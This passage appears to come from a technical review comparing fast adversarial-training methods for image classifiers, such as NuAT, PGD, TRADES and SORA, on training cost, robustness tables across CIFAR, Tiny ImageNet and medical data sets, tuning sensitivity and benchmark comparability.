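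| Training | Counted units | Seconds per epoch | Measured units | Epochs | Hours | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 190 | 2.0 | 30 | 1.58 | 43.10 |
| GAT | 3.2 | 328 | 3.5 | 85 | 7.74 | 50.12 |
| NuAT | 3.2 | 352 | 3.7 | 55 | 5.38 | 50.81 |
| NuAT-WA | 3.2 | 353 | 3.7 | 50 | 4.90 | 53.36 |
| NuAT-WA-H | 3.2 to 4.3 | 365 | 3.8 | 25 | 2.53 | 51.14 |
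| NuAT2-WA | 4.3 | 500 | 5.3 | 80 | 11.11 | 54.76 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 1,064 | 11.2 | 200 | 59.11 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 12.3 | 1,470 | 15.5 | 110 | 44.92 | 53.80 |
| AWP | 12 or more | 1,469 | 15.5 | 200 | 81.61 | 56.17 |

The count for PGD training is within 2% of the measurement. NuAT takes about half a unit longer than its count. The singular value decomposition probably accounts for part of that extra time, because GAT makes the same passes without one and finishes each epoch 24 seconds sooner. With 49,000 training images in batches of 64, those 24 seconds come to about 31 milliseconds per batch. That is far more time than the arithmetic requires, but graphics cards are slow at long chains of small calculations that depend on one another.

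TRADES has the largest gap, 3.2 units. Recomputing the clean output at each of the ten attack steps, instead of storing it, would add nine forward passes, or about three units, which would explain nearly all of the gap.

NuAT trained 11 times faster than PGD training, in 5.4 hours instead of 59.1. Only a factor of 3.0 comes from its faster updates. The other factor of 3.6 comes from training for 55 epochs instead of 200. PGD training can also use a shorter schedule, and would take about 16 hours for 55 epochs. The table doesn't give its accuracy after 55 epochs, so these times don't show how the two methods compare when given equal training time.

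The short hybrid run is still impressive. It came within about a point of PGD training's robust accuracy in 2.5 hours, and it beat random-start FGSM by eight points while taking about an hour longer. Of the three, however, only the hybrid run used averaged weights. Averaging added only about a second per epoch, so it would have added little training time to the other two as well.

Teymourian and colleagues estimate that NuAT, GradAlign and TRADES need memory for about three batches at once, partly because their updates compare outputs on different versions of the same images. PGD training needs memory for only one batch, however many steps it takes, because each step can discard the previous step's intermediate results. On a GPU with little memory, NuAT may therefore have to use smaller batches, which would change its penalty as well as its speed.

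### NuAT in other hands

Teymourian and colleagues retrained NuAT and more than a dozen other methods in their work on SORA, a single-step method that adapts its step size to the curvature of the loss. On each data set, nearly all the methods used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule. For most settings, the researchers averaged three runs with different random seeds.

ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement) takes two noisy copies of an image and a random point on the line between them. It penalises the squared gap between the loss at that point and the linear interpolation of the losses at the two copies. It avoids computing the derivative of a gradient, which GradAlign requires, but needs three forward passes. ELLE took twice as long as SORA and used three times as much memory.

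The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Each pair shows accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under AutoAttack. SENet-18 is a ResNet-18 that also learns how strongly to weight each channel, and ViT-Small is a vision transformer.

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | ViT-Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 79.05, 43.95 | 78.91, 43.96 | 79.44, 43.93 | 82.54, 45.26 | 36.56, 21.52 |
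| GradAlign | 82.40, 42.49 | 82.40, 42.49 | 82.75, 42.41 | 85.72, 43.63 | 43.42, 21.93 |
| ELLE | 83.74, 40.63 | 83.30, 40.33 | 83.68, 40.86 | 54.71, 16.89 | 45.02, 22.05 |
| NuAT | 75.09, 45.90 | 84.32, 18.60 | 86.39, 10.53 | 86.53, 7.13 | 58.39, 16.81 |
| SORA | 79.90, 43.83 | 79.68, 43.97 | 80.17, 43.82 | 83.44, 44.96 | 37.48, 21.71 |
| PGD-2 | 83.78, 42.30 | 83.78, 42.24 | 84.28, 42.72 | 87.27, 42.69 | 45.70, 22.21 |
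| PGD-10 | 79.37, 46.15 | 79.17, 46.46 | 79.62, 46.42 | 83.34, 47.17 | – |
| TRADES | 78.45, 46.50 | 78.19, 46.42 | 78.66, 46.54 | 80.43, 47.77 | – |

On PreActResNet-18, NuAT had the highest robust accuracy of any single-step method, two points above SORA and almost level with PGD-10, but its clean accuracy was nearly five points lower than SORA's. The accompanying text describes SORA as the most robust single-step method, which is wrong for this network.

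NuAT failed on the other convolutional networks. On ResNet-18, its robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 19.21 points. The published means and deviations are consistent with one good run, with about 75% clean and 46% robust accuracy, and two bad runs, with about 89% clean and 5% robust accuracy. On WideResNet-28-10, all three runs did badly.

This failure differs from ordinary catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to zero. The WideResNet kept 29.37% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 7.13% under AutoAttack. This 22-point gap is a sign of gradient masking. The gap for N-FGSM on the same network was four points.

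These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sriramanan and colleagues. Their ResNet-18 runs varied little and reached about 49% under AutoAttack, though they warned that single-step NuAT is less stable on large networks and long schedules. So differences between the two training recipes probably explain the discrepancy. Sriramanan and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.1 and gradually increased the penalty's weight from zero, while Teymourian and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.2.

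The attack may have differed too. Teymourian and colleagues described NuAT's training images as coming from random-start FGSM. If taken literally, this would mean the attack left out the nuclear norm. In some of Sriramanan and colleagues' tests, training had collapsed when the nuclear norm's weight in the attack was very low. But the count of four forward passes fits the full attack, so the description may be imprecise.

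CIFAR-100 was kinder to NuAT:

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | ViT-Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 53.43, 21.75 | 53.26, 21.81 | 52.30, 21.55 | 57.28, 23.74 | 22.53, 8.42 |
| GradAlign | 57.50, 20.67 | 57.24, 20.97 | 56.44, 20.71 | 60.43, 7.74 | 26.98, 8.64 |
| ELLE | 57.94, 19.70 | 57.53, 19.69 | 57.04, 19.41 | 2.17, 0.67 | 28.05, 8.28 |
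| NuAT | 49.66, 22.13 | 49.28, 22.19 | 47.58, 21.44 | 20.99, 2.54 | 16.94, 6.49 |
| SORA | 54.74, 21.56 | 54.50, 21.70 | 53.61, 21.76 | 58.58, 23.77 | 22.98, 8.31 |
| PGD-2 | 58.65, 20.72 | 58.41, 20.65 | 57.69, 20.55 | 62.96, 22.29 | 29.08, 8.61 |
| PGD-10 | 53.57, 22.88 | 53.39, 22.93 | 52.52, 22.40 | 57.97, 25.20 | – |
| TRADES | 55.42, 22.77 | 55.00, 22.79 | 54.11, 22.43 | 57.76, 24.85 | – |

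On the three 18-layer networks, NuAT was within one percentage point of PGD-10 under AutoAttack, again with lower clean accuracy. On the WideResNet, NuAT's averages are consistent with two runs staying at 1% accuracy, the chance level for 100 classes, and a third reaching about 61% clean and 6% robust accuracy. ELLE failed there because its penalty grew so large that it caused numerical overflow.

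Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and only the cheaper methods ran on it:

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 44.66, 15.77 | 45.19, 15.68 | 43.40, 15.25 |
| GradAlign | 47.61, 14.79 | 48.19, 15.12 | 47.00, 14.55 |
| ELLE | 48.77, 14.29 | 49.43, 14.40 | 48.42, 13.87 |
| NuAT | 34.80, 10.32 | 45.35, 2.39 | 26.88, 11.95 |
| SORA | 45.30, 15.38 | 45.83, 15.72 | 44.11, 15.20 |
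| PGD-2 | 48.64, 14.79 | 49.40, 15.13 | 48.07, 14.66 |

On a WideResNet-28-10, N-FGSM reached 16.58% under AutoAttack and SORA 14.31%, although SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher.

The tables contain errors. For Lin, Yu and Liu's penalty on abnormal examples, they list 33.03% clean accuracy and 43.96% accuracy under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An image counts as robust only if the network also classifies it correctly without an attack, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. The two averages may come from different sets of runs.

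### Medical images

Teymourian and colleagues added two medical data sets on which few people had tested single-step training. PathMNIST has nine classes of tissue from the bowel. TissueMNIST has eight classes of kidney cells in greyscale, and its perturbation budget was 3/255 instead of 8/255. The PathMNIST results are:

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | ViT-Small |
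| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 74.86, 1.90 | 71.90, 9.15 | 79.33, 18.98 | 84.01, 8.77 | 51.89, 7.47 |
| GradAlign | 45.71, 0.77 | 32.62, 0.72 | 41.02, 0.68 | 39.37, 1.69 | 32.31, 11.34 |
| ELLE | 79.80, 34.60 | 79.65, 36.22 | 76.45, 39.88 | 18.64, 18.64 | 18.64, 18.64 |
| NuAT | 82.73, 10.43 | 88.45, 4.40 | 86.37, 13.40 | 87.79, 13.01 | 83.40, 13.73 |
| SORA | 84.88, 35.54 | 84.02, 38.94 | 85.32, 34.76 | 86.53, 31.73 | 76.70, 25.74 |
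| PGD-2 | 83.49, 40.84 | 82.79, 42.36 | 82.37, 43.50 | 84.10, 38.68 | 74.28, 43.09 |
| PGD-10 | 77.62, 50.70 | 76.63, 48.41 | 76.23, 46.98 | 79.16, 49.47 | – |
| TRADES | 75.25, 48.28 | 18.64, 18.64 | 18.64, 18.64 | 56.96, 38.00 | – |

The repeated 18.64 comes from networks that predict the same class for every image. No attack can change their predictions, so their clean and robust accuracy are equal. NuAT's networks were useful classifiers of clean images, but all of them had lower robust accuracy than a network that always predicts the same class.

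N-FGSM and GradAlign avoid collapse on CIFAR-10 but fail here. SORA does much better, but it scores 9 to 18 points below PGD-10 and 3 to 17 points below PGD-2. PGD-2 is ordinary PGD training with two attack steps, and it needs one more unit of work per update than SORA.

On TissueMNIST the order changes again:

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 57.47, 48.15 | 57.38, 48.40 | 57.21, 48.56 |
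| GradAlign | 55.41, 15.51 | 48.24, 2.78 | 52.50, 0.01 |
| ELLE | 60.57, 42.67 | 59.18, 46.92 | 60.09, 44.36 |
| NuAT | 65.93, 9.91 | 65.95, 9.94 | 65.64, 10.52 |
| SORA | 58.86, 47.06 | 58.71, 47.36 | 57.90, 48.21 |
| PGD-2 | 59.40, 46.75 | 59.27, 47.15 | 59.11, 47.43 |
| PGD-10 | 57.75, 48.56 | 57.62, 48.66 | 57.19, 48.76 |
| TRADES | 53.43, 42.71 | 53.70, 42.13 | – |

N-FGSM is nearly as robust as PGD-10 here, while NuAT loses almost 40 points to both.

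PGD-2 is the most useful comparison for NuAT because it takes three units per update, about the same as NuAT's 3.2. It trained without collapse in every setting. Under AutoAttack, it beat NuAT in 17 of the 21 combinations of data set and network that include both. NuAT won the other four by 0.9 to 3.6 points, on PreActResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and on the three 18-layer networks for CIFAR-100. For someone with no time to tune, two plain PGD steps look like the better use of the same computation.

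### The penalty weight and the number of classes

Teymourian and colleagues set NuAT's penalty weight λ to 4 for data sets with about ten classes. Training collapsed on data sets with more classes, so they lowered λ to 1. They didn't explain the collapse, but the size of the nuclear norm may be the reason.

If an attack changes every logit by 1, up or down, on a batch of 128 images with ten classes, the matrix of changes has 1,280 entries and a Frobenius norm of about 36. Its rank is at most 10, so its nuclear norm is at most √10 times the Frobenius norm, or about 113. With 100 classes, the Frobenius norm is about 113 and the rank can reach 100, so the nuclear norm can reach about 1,131. From ten classes to 100, the penalty may grow tenfold, while the cross-entropy of a network that guesses evenly only doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6 per image.

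When the penalty dominates, the network can lower its loss most easily by giving every image the same logits. Perturbations then don't change the logits, so the penalty is zero, but the network cannot tell the classes apart. Two of the CIFAR-100 WideResNet runs seem to have ended this way even with λ at 1.

Sriramanan and colleagues had also used a lower weight on their 100-class subset of ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But they used a weight of 1 on MNIST, which has only ten classes, so the number of classes can't be the only factor.

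Too low a weight probably causes the opposite failure, high clean accuracy with little robustness. Both failures appeared in the Tiny ImageNet reruns with λ at 1. The SENet-18 reached only 26.88% on clean images, 17 points below N-FGSM, which suggests that the weight was too high and caused too much smoothing. The ResNet-18 matched N-FGSM on clean images, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.39%, so the same weight was apparently too low for it.

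### What tuning adds to the bill

A method that needs several trial runs loses its speed advantage. Based on measured seconds per epoch, one PGD-10 run takes as long as three NuAT runs or between five and six random-start FGSM runs of the same length. Unstable training has the same effect even at fixed settings. When Sriramanan and colleagues trained an older random-start version of FGSM ten times, five of the networks ended with zero robust accuracy. If half of all runs fail, getting one good network takes two runs on average, plus a multi-step attack on each network to check whether it failed.

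Teymourian and colleagues argued that a method which needs a search for each new data set no longer counts as fast. They varied the settings of several methods on PathMNIST. The pairs below are clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10:

| Method and setting | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM, step ε (default) | 79.05, 48.73 | 74.86, 18.84 |
| N-FGSM, step ε/2 | 86.57, 39.84 | 85.16, 37.08 |
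| ELLE, weight 1,000 | 83.74, 45.10 | 79.80, 40.52 |
| ELLE, weight 4,000 | 81.12, 44.27 | 83.52, 43.08 |
| ELLE, weight 16,000 | 74.90, 40.70 | 77.70, 44.21 |

Halving N-FGSM's step doubled its robust accuracy on PathMNIST but lowered it by nine points on CIFAR-10. GradAlign reached at most 8.65% robust accuracy on PathMNIST across the five weights tested. The paper's case against ELLE is weaker. The paper describes ELLE's good settings for the two data sets as mutually exclusive, but a weight of 4,000 lowered robust accuracy by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 2.6 points on PathMNIST.

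SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under PGD-10 ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% across 27 combinations of its settings. Raising one constant from 0.02 to 0.05, with the others at their chosen values, cut accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%. Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose that constant, so SORA's lead on this data set is partly due to tuning. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and TissueMNIST results are better evidence that the settings work on other data sets, because they came from first runs. The published searches did not include NuAT, and a different λ might have kept some of its networks from failing.

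### ImageNet-100 is not one data set

Several papers report results on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes from ImageNet, but they don't all use the same classes. Sriramanan and colleagues chose their classes at random and held back a fifth of the training images for validation. Teymourian and colleagues used a class list from a public repository and trained on about 117,000 images. A subset with many dog breeds is harder to classify than one with classes as different as dogs, buses and teapots, so the choice of classes alone can change every score.

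The training also differed. Sriramanan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs, while Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 in batches of 32, once per method. Teymourian and colleagues' models scored 15.52% under AutoAttack with N-FGSM, 17.18% with the penalty on abnormal examples and 18.56% with SORA.

NuAT's 31.96% in the earlier paper is 13 points above SORA's result in the later one, but this does not show that NuAT is the better method, because almost every result in the earlier paper is higher than any of these. Random-start FGSM reached 20.66% there, more than SORA did in the later paper, although SORA is the more robust of the two on CIFAR-10. The later comparison does not include NuAT. Even within the later paper, SORA leads the penalty on abnormal examples by only 69 of 5,000 test images, with one run of each method.

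### The FastAT Benchmark

To remove such differences, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, put more than twenty fast training methods into one code base and required them all to use the same network architectures, training schedules, optimisers, learning-rate policies and data augmentation. They also banned any training images beyond the original set, including synthetic ones. Teymourian and colleagues described their comparison as covering a wider range of data sets and networks.

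The rule about architectures removes a large source of confusion. In Sriramanan and colleagues' tables, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points for PGD training and 4.7 points for TRADES and AWP. NuAT and TRADES were only 0.2 points apart on ResNet-18, so comparing one method on the large network with another on the small one would mostly measure the effect of the network.

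A shared learning-rate schedule may not suit methods that come with their own. Sriramanan and colleagues designed one for NuAT that ends with two sudden drops. On ResNet-18 without weight averaging, this schedule gave 49.46% accuracy under their 100-step GAMA attack, compared with 48.70% for a smooth schedule. With weight averaging, the smooth schedule was better, at 50.97% against 50.63%. A benchmark that fixes one schedule would therefore favour one of these versions of NuAT by less than a point.

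Comparisons also need to account for batch size. Teymourian and colleagues varied it only for N-FGSM and SORA, neither of which uses a batch-coupled loss. For N-FGSM, which treats every image separately, accuracy under PGD-10 was 46.02% with batches of 32, 48.73% with 128 and 46.91% with 512. For NuAT, changing the batch size with λ fixed would also change the balance between the two parts of the loss.
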